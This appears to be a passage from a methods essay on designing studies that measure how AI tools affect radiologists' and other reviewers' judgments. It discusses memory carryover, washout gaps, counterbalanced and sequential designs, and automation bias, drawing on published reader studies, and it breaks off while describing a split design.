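### Influence without recognition

Recognising a case does not necessarily change the judgment. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2012), in *Image recognition and consistency of response*, used data from the catheter experiment to compare each radiologist's first and second answers on the 20 repeated X-rays. If memory had influenced the second answer, the two answers should have agreed more often on the X-rays that the radiologist recognised. Instead, there was a slight trend towards less agreement on those X-rays.

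In a similar experiment on lung nodules, *Consistency of response and image recognition pulmonary nodules* (2014), 13 radiologists read 40 chest X-rays and, a few days later, a second set of 40, half of which were repeats from the first. Five of the six analyses showed no significant link between recognition and consistency. The sixth showed slightly greater consistency for recognised images (p = 0.04), but a single borderline result among six is weak evidence of an effect.

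Both experiments are reassuring about conscious recognition, but they compare recognised images with unrecognised ones, so they would miss any influence that affects both. The two groups of images may also differ in other ways. If the recognised X-rays were unusual, they may have been harder to read consistently, which could hide an effect of memory.

Kallergi's experiment provides evidence of memory that does not depend on whether readers recognized the scans. Two readers denied remembering scans they had read within the previous two days. The second and third readings used the same images and the first used fewer, yet the second reading matched the first rather than the third. Memory is the obvious explanation, but the third reading was also the readers' third encounter with the patients, and their habits may have shifted over the month.

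Implicit memory is memory that affects performance without conscious recollection. A reviewer might finish a case faster the second time because its layout is familiar, yet sincerely report that the case is new. Haygood and Evans wrote in 2018 that nobody had studied how large this effect is for medical images.

The second look can also add information that the first one missed. Schill and colleagues had each radiologist rate the same mammograms twice, without AI. When they averaged the ratings made 30 images apart, the area under the ROC curve for telling cancers from normal images rose from 0.716 to 0.745. But the radiologists had only three seconds per look, so they had more left to notice than they would have after an unhurried reading.

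### How long to wait

Haygood and Evans conclude that a gap of three or four weeks is most likely enough and that anything over seven weeks is probably unnecessary. The seven-week figure comes from the experiment on bone and joint X-rays. The shorter figure comes from general research into memory, which finds that most forgetting happens in the first month and that it then levels off. In one older experiment that Evans and colleagues cite, memory for miscellaneous photographs had fallen to chance after 28 days. None of the radiology experiments tested recognition at two or three weeks.

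Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, note that people who still remember a picture after a month may remember it for a year. Because of this levelling off, extending a gap from four weeks to eight may do little to help reviewers forget the few cases that cause the most trouble.

This is partly why Haygood and Evans rank counterbalancing above a gap, and they think it can make a gap unnecessary when time is short. They mainly had in mind comparisons between ways of displaying an image, where the reviewer has only the image and their own answer to remember. None of these recognition experiments measured memory for an AI tool's advice.

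They also recommend large test sets and a new random order for each viewing. People remember the first and last items in a series best, and recognising one image can prompt recognition of the next if the two appear in the same order again.

Common practice has been less strict. Haygood, Smith and Sun reviewed 110 imaging experiments published between 1973 and 2016 and found 68 that were open to bias from memory. Of the 52 that reported whether they used a gap, 30 had a gap of two weeks or less, including six with none. In 15 of the 68, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader, so counterbalancing could not make up for a short gap. By contrast, *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of how lighting affects the reading of brain scans, used a gap of more than six months and cites Ryan's experiment as the reason.

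### Text, code and problems that stay solved

All these experiments used pictures, most of them chest X-rays or mammograms. Haygood and Evans warn that even within radiology, nobody knows whether several views of the same ankle are easier to remember than one. The experiments did not directly measure how long a lawyer remembers a contract or a programmer remembers a bug.

Research on expertise gives some reason to worry that reviewers will remember cases. Evans and colleagues point out that computer programmers and chess masters memorise meaningful material from their own fields better than other people do, but lose this advantage when the material is scrambled. A programmer who has understood a piece of code can connect it to many things they already know, which makes it easier to remember. However, people generally remember pictures far better than words, so reviewers may forget the exact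 wording of a document sooner than they would forget an X-ray.

A reviewer who has forgotten the wording of a case may still remember its solution, which is often what matters. Suppose a programmer spends 40 minutes finding out that a program crashes because a loop runs once too often, and five minutes fixing it. Two months later, the programmer may have forgotten nearly every line of the code but still remember the loop, leaving almost nothing to find. If only one programmer in four remembered the cause and skipped the search, the average time in the second round would fall from 45 minutes to 35, a saving of 22% without any AI. The same can happen with legal problems and puzzles when the difficulty lies in one idea. It seldom happens with chest X-rays, because a reviewer who remembers finding a nodule somewhere has seen dozens of similar images and may not know which one contained it.

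How well reviewers remember cases probably depends more on the type of task than on whether the cases are pictures or texts. Someone who checks thousands of similar emails for relevance to a lawsuit, at a few seconds each, is in much the same position as a radiologist reading a pile of normal chest X-rays, and a gap of a few weeks may well be enough. Someone who spends an hour on each of five software bugs works under almost all the conditions that make cases memorable: a long time on each case, few cases, distinctive material and answers that fit in a sentence. It would be rash to assume that the three or four weeks used in radiology is long enough for such a task.

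Researchers who want to reuse such cases can test the planned interval on their own material. A few people would solve a set of problems without AI and, after the interval, solve the same problems mixed with new ones of matched difficulty, again without AI. Comparing how quickly and how well they solve the old and new problems would also detect memories they do not know they have. If they are still much faster on the old problems after the longest wait the study allows, each person should get each problem only once.

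## Judging every case twice with a gap between

Reviewers seem to forget most routine cases within a few weeks, at least when the cases look much alike. Researchers can therefore have every reviewer judge every case twice, once alone and once with AI, with a washout between the rounds. The FDA recommends a version of this crossed design that works as follows:

1. Researchers randomly divide the cases into two groups, A and B.
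2. In the first session, each reviewer judges group A alone and group B with the AI.
3. The reviewers take a break of several weeks.
4. In the second session, they judge group A with the AI and group B alone.
5. Researchers compare the aided and unaided judgments across all the cases.

Some studies use a simpler version, in which everyone judges all the cases alone in the first round and all of them with AI in the second.

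Crossed designs are popular because each reviewer and each case serves as its own control. A sharp-eyed reviewer raises the scores both with and without AI, and a barely visible tumour lowers both, so neither distorts the difference. According to the FDA, having all readers read all cases also gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. This matters when confirmed cancers are hard to collect.

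### How the order of the rounds biases the result

Suppose a study measures recall in percentage points. Let *m* be the reviewers' average recall when they judge fresh cases alone, and *t* the true effect of the AI. Three other quantities affect the second round:

- *p* is the gain from being in the second round at all. Reviewers would show it even on new cases, because they have practised the task and know the software.
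- *cU* is the carryover from having already judged the same case unaided.
- *cA* is the carryover from having already judged the same case with the AI.

If these effects simply add up, each order gives a different estimate of *t*:

| Order | Recall in round one | Recall in round two | Aided minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided first | *m* | *m* + *t* + *p* + *cU* | *t* + *p* + *cU* |
| Aided first | *m* + *t* | *m* + *p* + *cA* | *t* − *p* − *cA* |

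When everyone starts unaided, the result includes both the practice gain and the carryover. A counterbalanced study uses each order for half of the readings and averages the two differences:

[(*t* + *p* + *cU*) + (*t* − *p* − *cA*)] / 2 = *t* + (*cU* − *cA*)/2

The practice gain cancels out, however large it is. The carryover cancels out only if it is equally strong in both directions.

For example, suppose the AI truly adds 5 points, with *p* = 1, *cU* = 2 and *cA* = 4. A study in which everyone starts unaided would report a gain of 8 points, 3 too many. If everyone started with the AI, the study would report no gain. The counterbalanced study would report a gain of 4 points, 1 too few.

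*cA* is likely to be larger than *cU*. A reviewer who first reads an X-ray alone can remember only what they found themselves, and the AI will probably mark much of that again in the second round, so the memory adds little. A reviewer who first reads the X-ray with the AI may remember a nodule they would never have found alone. Suppose the AI reveals ten such nodules in every hundred, and the reviewer still remembers four of them in the later unaided round. Those four count as unaided finds, so *cA* is 4 points.

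Bad advice carries over too. If the AI's advice convinced a reviewer that a harmless shadow was a nodule, the reviewer may still believe it when reading the case alone a month later. Remembered advice makes the unaided judgments more like the aided ones, so the comparison tends to understate both the AI's benefit and its harm.

The best argument for starting unaided is that reviewers cannot remember advice they have not yet received. If thorough training reduced the practice gain *p* to zero and a long gap reduced *cU* to half a point, while *cA* stayed at 4, the fixed order would be off by half a point and the counterbalanced one by 1.75. But the fixed order depends on the practice gain being small, and a study that uses only this order cannot show whether it is. Counterbalancing removes the practice gain whatever its size.

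Analysing the two rounds of a counterbalanced study separately provides a useful check. In round one nobody has seen any case before, so the difference between aided and unaided judgments is *t*, or 5 points in the example. In round two it is *t* + *cU* − *cA*, or 3 points. A clear drop from one round to the next suggests that memory of the AI's advice has improved the unaided judgments. The check is imprecise because the aided and unaided judgments within a single round come from different cases or different people, but reporting both figures requires no extra data.

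Researchers can vary the order across reviewers or across cases. If half the reviewers start with the AI and half without, each person's practice gain still distorts that person's own result, and the gains cancel only in the average. With five or six reviewers, one fast learner can skew that average. The FDA's half-and-half arrangement avoids this because every reviewer works with and without the AI in both sessions. But reviewers may pick up a general habit from the AI, such as checking the top of the lungs more carefully, and apply it to the unaided cases in the same session.

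### What a gap can and cannot remove

A washout reduces *cU* and *cA*, though least for the unusual cases that people remember for years.

The gap does not reduce *p* in the same way. Someone who has learned to use the viewing software will still know how to use it a month later. A long gap can even increase *p*, because reviewers keep working and learning. A trainee may see hundreds of other patients between the rounds, and in a fixed-order study, any resulting improvement is counted as an effect of the AI.

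A gap also won't necessarily erase general lessons a reviewer learned from the AI. A reviewer who started checking the top of the lungs because the AI kept marking nodules there may keep doing so even after forgetting all of those cases.

The FDA advises leaving at least four weeks between sessions in which readers see the same cases, and says longer gaps may be advisable. It asks manufacturers who want a shorter or longer gap to supply data supporting it. Haygood and Evans similarly thought three or four weeks would most likely be enough.

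The FDA lists this September 2022 advice as final guidance, but it does not bind manufacturers. In its account of a petition to exempt some radiology AI from premarket review, the American College of Radiology notes that the agency commonly recommends studies with many readers and cases, although the regulations do not explicitly require them. But AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that over several years the FDA put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one category of detection software, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results.

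Of the 34 studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, the systematic review of cancer imaging, 21 would meet the four-week standard. Their gaps were about four weeks or longer, including two of six months. Three others had gaps of only a week or two, and in one, readers saw the AI's output two to six hours after their first reading. Nearly all the rest had no gap or did not report one.

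The review's table mentions a reversed order for only one study, though others may have varied the order without the review recording it. In the review's headline result, across the 23 studies it could combine, recall rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. Where readers always started unaided, these gains include any improvement from practice. The review reports concerns about bias in half of its 34 studies.

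*Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) tested AI on chest X-rays with a randomised crossover, which varied whether readers worked with or without AI first. It used this design because reading order or recall might have biased earlier studies in which readers saw the AI's output after answering alone.

### Everyone unaided first

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the fixed order at a hospital in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them without AI over six weeks, waited a month, then read them again over another six weeks with an AI tool that highlighted suspicious areas and gave risk scores.

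| | Recall, alone and with AI | Specificity, alone and with AI | Seconds per case, alone and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine junior residents | 56.9%, 61.6% | 94.6%, 96.3% | 70.0, 50.1 |
| Four senior residents | 55.4%, 64.1% | 96.7%, 96.7% | 58.2, 50.1 |
| Four consultants | 68.5%, 70.5% | 96.0%, 97.0% | 81.0, 70.2 |

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that a crossover was not feasible for logistical reasons, and that some of the improvement in efficiency may have come from familiarity. In their defence, they point to the washout, a pilot session before the study, and the reordering of cases for the second round.

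The washout does fairly well at keeping readers from remembering cases. Because each round lasted six weeks, a reader saw the same case again after about ten weeks on average, and never after less than a month. Few readers can have remembered many of the 500 mammograms. Reshuffling the cases also helps, because it keeps one familiar case from reminding readers of the next.

Neither measure deals with practice. By the start of the second round, each radiologist had already judged 500 mammograms using the study's software and form. Reshuffling the cases does not undo that practice, and a pilot session can provide only the first part of it. The 13 residents also had, on average, over two months of further training between their first and second readings. Nobody had told the readers how many women had cancer, but after 500 cases some may have guessed that the proportion was high.

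To account for the whole gain in recall, *p* + *cU* would have to be 2 points for the consultants, 4.7 for the junior residents and 8.7 for the senior residents. The consultants' gain could be due to chance anyway (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 6.4). If the true figure were 3, as in the example above, the juniors would still have a gain of 1.7 points and the seniors 5.7. So the seniors' result is the hardest to explain without the AI.

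The time savings are less convincing because the recorded time included filling in the form, which tends to get quicker with repetition. Junior residents saved almost 20 seconds per case, more than twice as much as senior residents, but they may also have had the most to gain from practice.

A small control group could have tested the defence directly. If a few of the 17 radiologists had read the cases alone in both rounds, their improvement would have given a rough estimate of how much the others would have improved without the AI.

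The study's results also call for caution because the 8,500 judgments per round, from seventeen radiologists reading 500 cases, are not independent. Judgments by the same reader tend to be similar, as do judgments of the same case. Goh and colleagues accounted for this by using the Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis method to compare areas under the ROC curve. The method calculates the area for each reader in each condition, then compares the average difference between conditions with how much that difference varies across readers, while accounting for the shared cases. The area rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for junior residents and from 0.85 to 0.88 for senior residents, but neither rise was statistically significant.

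### Half the cases with AI, then the other half

*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) used the half-and-half order in two studies of chest CT scans. Six radiologists in the United States read scans from 330 patients, and six in Japan read scans from 297. Each radiologist read half the cases with AI and half without, waited a month, and then read them all again with the halves swapped. Two of the American radiologists became unavailable midway and were replaced, but the same person always did both readings of a given case.

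The AI mainly reduced false alarms. Specificity rose by 5.5 points in the United States, from 57% to 63%, and by 6.7 points in Japan, from 23% to 30%. Specificity was low because the researchers chose difficult cases, including healthy patients with suspicious nodules. Recall hardly changed in the United States (67.3% and 67.5%). In Japan it went from 98% to 100%, but only 17 of the patients had cancer, too few to detect a modest change.

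Practice cannot explain the rise in specificity, because half of the aided readings came in the first session and half in the second. Only a difference in carryover could, and for the AI to have had no effect, *cU* would have to exceed *cA* by 11 points in the American study and by more than 13 in the Japanese one. That is hard to believe after a month's gap, especially since *cA* is probably larger. If it is, the AI raised specificity somewhat more than the studies found, and it may have slightly improved recall in the American study even though the aided and unaided figures were nearly identical.

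The order of the rounds does not show whether other radiologists would benefit as much. Kiraly and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for specificity by repeatedly resampling the cases while keeping the same six readers, so the intervals show how much the result might vary with other patients but not with other radiologists. The FDA recommends intervals that account for both.

### Reading time

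The order of the rounds especially affects how long people take, because they usually get faster at a task they repeat. The half-and-half studies still suggest that AI can save time. In Japan, where Kiraly and colleagues had usable timings, radiologists were 14 seconds (about 8%) faster per case with AI. Five of the six readers were faster. Each reader used the AI for half the cases in each session, so practice should not have favoured the AI even in the individual results.

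*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger time saving with the same kind of order. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, on 20 brain scans. The sessions were at least four weeks apart, with an average gap of 45 days. With AI, mean reading time fell by 24%, from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds. The radiologists were told to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which may have sped up their search.

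A newer study in Munich tested four commercial AI tools on a much larger set of cases. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, Lemke and colleagues (2026) had five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each tool. The sessions were 14 days apart, and the order of the cases was random. Three of the five radiologists were significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case at the median.

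Randomising the cases does nothing about practice, so how much of this saving came from the AI depends on the order of the five conditions. If the unaided round came first, the radiologists had already read 1,200 patients' X-rays before they used any of the tools. Researchers can prevent this with a Latin square, a schedule in which each condition appears once in every position. With five conditions and five readers, each reader follows a different order:

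| Reader | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 | AI 4 |
| 2 | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 | AI 4 | Alone |
| 3 | AI 2 | AI 3 | AI 4 | Alone | AI 1 |
| 4 | AI 3 | AI 4 | Alone | AI 1 | AI 2 |
| 5 | AI 4 | Alone | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |

This schedule spreads the practice gain evenly over the conditions, but only on average across the five readers. Reader 1 would still be slowest in the unaided round for lack of practice, while reader 2 would reach that round with the most practice. A finding such as "three of five readers were faster" would therefore still be hard to interpret. The schedule also nearly always puts AI 2 straight after AI 1. Ten different orders, and so at least ten readers, would be needed for every condition to follow every other equally often.

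The study's accuracy result is easier to interpret. None of the four tools consistently improved accuracy, and some readers were less accurate with some tools for nodules and for fluid around the lungs, because of extra false alarms. If the unaided round came first, practice should have helped readers in the AI-assisted round, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. Readers could have remembered cases and repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden a benefit, and the two-week gap was only half what the FDA recommends. But 1,200 patients' chest X-rays are a lot to remember, so memory seems unlikely to have hidden a large improvement.

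AI can improve accuracy without saving time. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. The average reading time was 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

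### When the AI is wrong

Practice and a second look usually make reviewers better, so a fixed order is most likely to mislead when it shows an improvement. A decline is harder to explain by practice or a second look. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a large decline. Ten experienced readers from the UK's breast-screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases on which the AI was wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked as suspicious.

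On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median recall fell from 71% (10 cancers) alone to 39% (between five and six) with AI. If the readers had improved with practice, the AI's true effect would be even more harmful than this drop suggests.

But on healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers who trusted the AI too much should have raised more false alarms on these mammograms, not fewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers flagged when reading alone. Only two flagged it with AI, even though the AI had marked it in three places.

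One possible explanation is that readers had a higher threshold in the second round, so they flagged fewer cases of every kind. That would lower recall and raise specificity, and it could have happened without any AI. Another is that the AI's marks reassured them. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and the three on that mammogram scored only 35, 35 and 10.

The readers' eye movements offer some evidence against a general change between rounds. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on fewer points per second with AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that such changes appeared only where the AI was wrong. If the second round itself had made readers search differently, the change should have appeared in the other cases too. However, the AI had correctly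 left only six healthy women's mammograms unmarked, so the comparison for that group is weak. Swapping the order for half the cases would have been a better test.

Even if the AI caused the whole decline, the study does not measure how much harm the tool would do in a clinic. The AI found only 26 of the 40 cancers in the test set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women, because the researchers had deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong. The FDA recommends against choosing cases by how the AI performed on them in studies that assess a tool for approval. Taib and colleagues needed many such errors because they wanted to find out how readers respond to bad advice.

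Kim and colleagues studied false marks with the order swapped. Half of their 20 brain scans contained at least one place where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of these places. When they saw the AI's marks, they were certain in only 7. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings with or without the marks.

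Practice cannot easily explain the change among the inexperienced readers, because each reader saw some of the false marks in the first session and some in the second. Memory would more likely have reduced the change, since someone who remembered a false mark would be more suspicious when reading alone. The split was not quite even, with four false-mark cases in one group of scans and six in the other. The 30 ratings also came from only three people looking at the same ten places, but the statistical test treated them as 30 separate pairs, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

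Both studies found that experienced readers can resist an AI's false marks. More worryingly, Taib and colleagues also found that experienced readers overlook cancers when the AI does not mark them. The swapped order used by Kim and colleagues cannot confirm this second finding, because they did not select scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm.

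## Answering alone first and then seeing the AI

Researchers can collect both judgments in one sitting, so they don't have to wait for reviewers to forget a case. The reviewer commits to an answer alone, then sees the AI's output and keeps or revises that answer. Researchers compare the final answers with the first ones.

Imaging researchers call this procedure a sequential design, and psychologists call it the Judge-Advisor System. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, people made a yes-or-no prediction about a stranger from a profile, saw one or more AI predictions with explanations, and then predicted again.

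In this design, reviewers are supposed to remember the case and their first answer, as a doctor does when asking a colleague for a second opinion. The design also costs little and gives more consistent results than two separate sessions, because people often judge the same case differently on different days.

In *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010) show how much steadier the estimate of the software's effect is when readers answer alone first and then see its output. Nineteen readers looked for polyps on CT scans of the colon from 100 patients, with and without software that marks suspicious spots. The software's effect on recall had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 9.7 percentage points when the comparison was a separate unaided session. The interval was 1.5 to 5.4 points, less than half as wide, when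 the comparison was the readers' first answers from the same sitting.

### Which answers the advice changed

The reviewer in the earlier worked example found 14 of 20 positive cases alone and 17 with AI, while false alarms among the 80 negative cases rose from 6 to 11. If both sets of answers came from one sitting, they might break down like this:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
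| First answer right | 80 (13 positive, 67 negative) | 8 (1 positive, 7 negative) |
| First answer wrong | 6 (4 positive, 2 negative) | 6 (2 positive, 4 negative) |

The number of right answers fell only from 88 to 86, but the reviewer changed 14 answers, eight from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these changed answers to check whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. An eight-to-six split is not (p = 0.79). With several reviewers, the test needs adjusting because their answers are not independent.

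Adding the AI's own answer divides the table further. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) lists all eight combinations of right and wrong for the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the reviewer's final answer. If the first answer was right but the AI's and the final answer were wrong, the reviewer probably followed bad advice. If the first and final answers were wrong but the AI's was right, the reviewer ignored good advice. Sometimes a reviewer abandons an answer that the AI agreed with. In a yes-or-no task, the reviewer cannot have been following the AI's advice, which suggests that they had second thoughts.

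The results also depend on whether reviewers may withdraw a finding or only add new ones. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* let readers withdraw findings, but also analysed the data as if they could not. An add-only rule would change the example above from 17 positive cases found and 11 false alarms to 18 and 13. Recall can never fall and specificity can never rise under this rule, however good or bad the AI is.

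### The missing control

The table of changed answers cannot separate the AI's contribution from the second-look effect. In the example, the reviewer caught four of the six cases they had first missed, but might have caught some of them by looking again without AI.

A control condition could settle this. After each first answer, the software would randomly either show the AI's output or just prompt the reviewer to look again. Reviewers would look twice either way, so the difference between final answers with and without the AI's output would measure what the AI added.

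Reviewers' first answers may also differ from the ones they would give with only one chance. Nishikawa, quoted in AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*, warned that radiologists may read less vigilantly when they know they will get another chance, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. Reviewers might also try harder so that the AI has nothing to correct, and its usefulness would then be understated. Ending some cases after the first answer, at random and without warning, would give reviewers a reason to treat every first answer as final.

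Obuchowski and colleagues tested whether first answers are a fair baseline. On the colon scans, recall was 46.6% in the separate unaided session, 48.7% for first answers in the same sitting and 52.1% with the software. Specificity was 92.9%, 91.7% and 90.4%, respectively. Readers therefore flagged slightly more when they knew the software would follow, and the software's apparent gain in recall was 3.4 points over first answers, compared with 5.5 over the separate session. The differences were even smaller with three radiologists and 200 chest X-rays. Obuchowski and colleagues concluded that the two designs give similar estimates.

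That is reassuring about the baseline, but both comparisons used the same aided answers, which readers gave after they had already studied the scan alone. The comparisons therefore can't show how much of the rise from 48.7% to 52.1% readers would have achieved by looking again without the AI.

An extra look can help that much when it comes from another person. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports a study of 12 radiologists and 300 chest X-rays. Average recall for lung nodules was 64% for one reader alone, 67.8% for one reader with software and 73.1% for two readers combined. The same person looking twice would probably gain less, since they would tend to repeat their own mistakes.

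Some studies include data that could serve as a rough control for repetition but don't use it that way. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays alone and then with software, and repeated the process a month later with a different version of the software. Comparing their two unaided readings would show roughly how much repetition contributes, though memory of the software's marks could also improve the second reading. According to the paper, its statistics did not control for repeated exposure or reading order.

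### When the tool is a second check

The sequential design matches real use when people consult a tool only after reaching their own conclusion. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers of colon scans used software this way. Their recall rose from 57.5% to 64.4%, while specificity went from 91.0% to 89.0%, a change that could be due to chance. A hospital that adopts this procedure gets both the second look and the software, so it needs to know their combined gain. Before paying for the software, it would still want the missing control, a second look without the software, because that takes only extra time.

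Many tools show their output as soon as the case opens. Reviewers then have no first answer to defend, and the output can influence how they examine the case. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, readers looked more quickly and superficially at areas the AI had wrongly marked (reported in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Comparing first and final answers in a sequential study cannot capture this influence.

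### Comparing the two workflows

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding on 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight had to record provisional answers before seeing it. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists accepted it 71% of the time if they had seen the flag from the start and 65% if they had answered first.

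The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Comparing findings just above and just below that threshold gives a sharper test, because they were much alike except for the flag. Radiologists were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it when they saw the AI's output from the start, but only 11 points more likely when they had answered first.

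The eight radiologists who answered first revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, a number equal to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. A researcher who ran a sequential study of these eight alone would have concluded that the AI hardly influences radiologists, but the other group's response to the flags suggests otherwise.

The radiologists who saw the AI from the start were more influenced by it but only slightly more accurate. They were right on 91% of findings, compared with 90% for those who answered first and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, those who saw the AI from the start were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These small differences are uncertain because each group had so few people.

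The reluctance to revise is a form of anchoring, in which people stay too close to an earlier judgment, here their own. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, give a formula that shows what it costs. If reviewers never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, then

final accuracy = share of cases where both are right + (share where they disagree × proportion of disagreements resolved correctly).

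Suppose the reviewer is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and the AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of cases, and they disagree on 26%. A reviewer who always keeps their first answer is right on 80% of cases, and one who always switches to the AI's answer is right on 90%. A reviewer who resolves four out of five disagreements correctly is right on 93%, which is better than the reviewer or the AI alone.

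Some designers want people to answer first because doing so might protect them from bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make accountants stick to a wrong first estimate.

In their 2023 paper, Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in two experiments with simulated AI. Twelve radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans, half in each order, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Separately, 44 doctors read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these doctors, 21 answered first and 23 saw the AI first. The table gives their accuracy when the AI offered no explanation:

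| | Alone | Answering first | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less specialised | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee MRI, more specialised | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

Across all the knee scans, radiologists were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI first (p = 0.033), but the table shows no such advantage. The advantage came from the scans on which the AI also highlighted the regions behind its diagnosis. On those scans, radiologists scored 73% and 80% when they answered first, compared with 83% and 86% when they saw the AI first.

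The ECG difference is much larger, but it compares different people, and the group that saw the AI first never gave unaided answers. Novices who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The novices who saw the AI first scored 83%, so they must have corrected many of its errors, although novices in the other group were right only 45% of the time alone. The order may well have mattered, but the group that saw the AI first may also have been better at reading ECGs.

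By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity* describes a study of colon scans by Halligan and colleagues in which software helped more as a second check than during the first reading. A sequential study may therefore overstate or understate the benefit of a tool visible from the start, and no standard correction can convert one result into the other.

### A four-week gap with the old answers on display

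Reviewers' second answers are not independent of their first if they get the first ones back, even after a gap of several weeks. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents rated 223 breasts on BI-RADS, a scale of suspicion that ran from 1 to 5 in this study. Several weeks later, they got their first answers back and rated the same breasts again.

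In the second round, with AI, the residents changed 216 of 2,230 ratings, or 9.7%. Of these changes, 131 moved the rating closer to the experts' consensus and 80 moved it farther away. The residents changed only 3.6% of the ratings in which they had been most confident, but about a quarter of those in which they had expressed low confidence. Recall for breasts that the experts rated 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, while specificity stayed at 93.8%.

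Residents mostly changed their ratings in the direction the AI suggested. Where it reported nothing, they lowered 67 ratings and raised 12; where it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered three. But a careful second look without AI would also tend to raise the ratings of suspicious breasts and lower those of harmless ones, so the pattern does not prove that the AI caused every change. For 79 of the 216 changes, the residents said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and for another 70 they said they had trusted it over their own judgment.

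The paper acknowledges that nobody reread the mammograms without AI, and that fully independent readings might have produced more changes. In a single sitting, the residents would have had the same training for both answers. The gap gave them four more weeks of training, and their old ratings still tied their second answers to the first.

### Why the total time is not the aided time

Suppose a reviewer takes 60 seconds to judge a case alone and another 15 to check the AI's marks. The total of 75 seconds is the right figure for a tool used as a second check. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD helps detect smaller lesions on CT colonography* describes a prospective study of colon scans in which checking the software's results added less than two minutes on average.

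The total time is misleading for a tool that is visible from the start. It always includes a complete unaided reading, so the AI can never appear to save time, even if it would halve the work in practice. The 15 seconds can't be used instead, because the reviewer already knows the case by then.

In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who answered first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, and those who saw the AI from the start took 152, although the team had expected answering first to take longer. The means were almost equal (191 and 189 seconds). Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so groups of 8 and 11 could easily hide a real difference. To time a tool that is visible from the start, researchers need reviewers who see its output immediately, on cases they have not already judged.

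## Splitting a case set so that nobody sees a case twice

To compare review times with and without an AI tool fairly, researchers need reviewers who are new to every case. In a split design, each reviewer judges half of the cases alone and the other half with AI. Because nobody sees a case twice, reviewers have no earlier answers to defend, and the study can run in a single session without a break for them to forget the cases.

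The aided cases must be as hard as the unaided ones. Researchers can arrange this as follows:

1. They sort the cases into groups by the reference standard and by difficulty, for example into obvious nodules, faint nodules, clear lungs and healthy lungs with confusing shadows.
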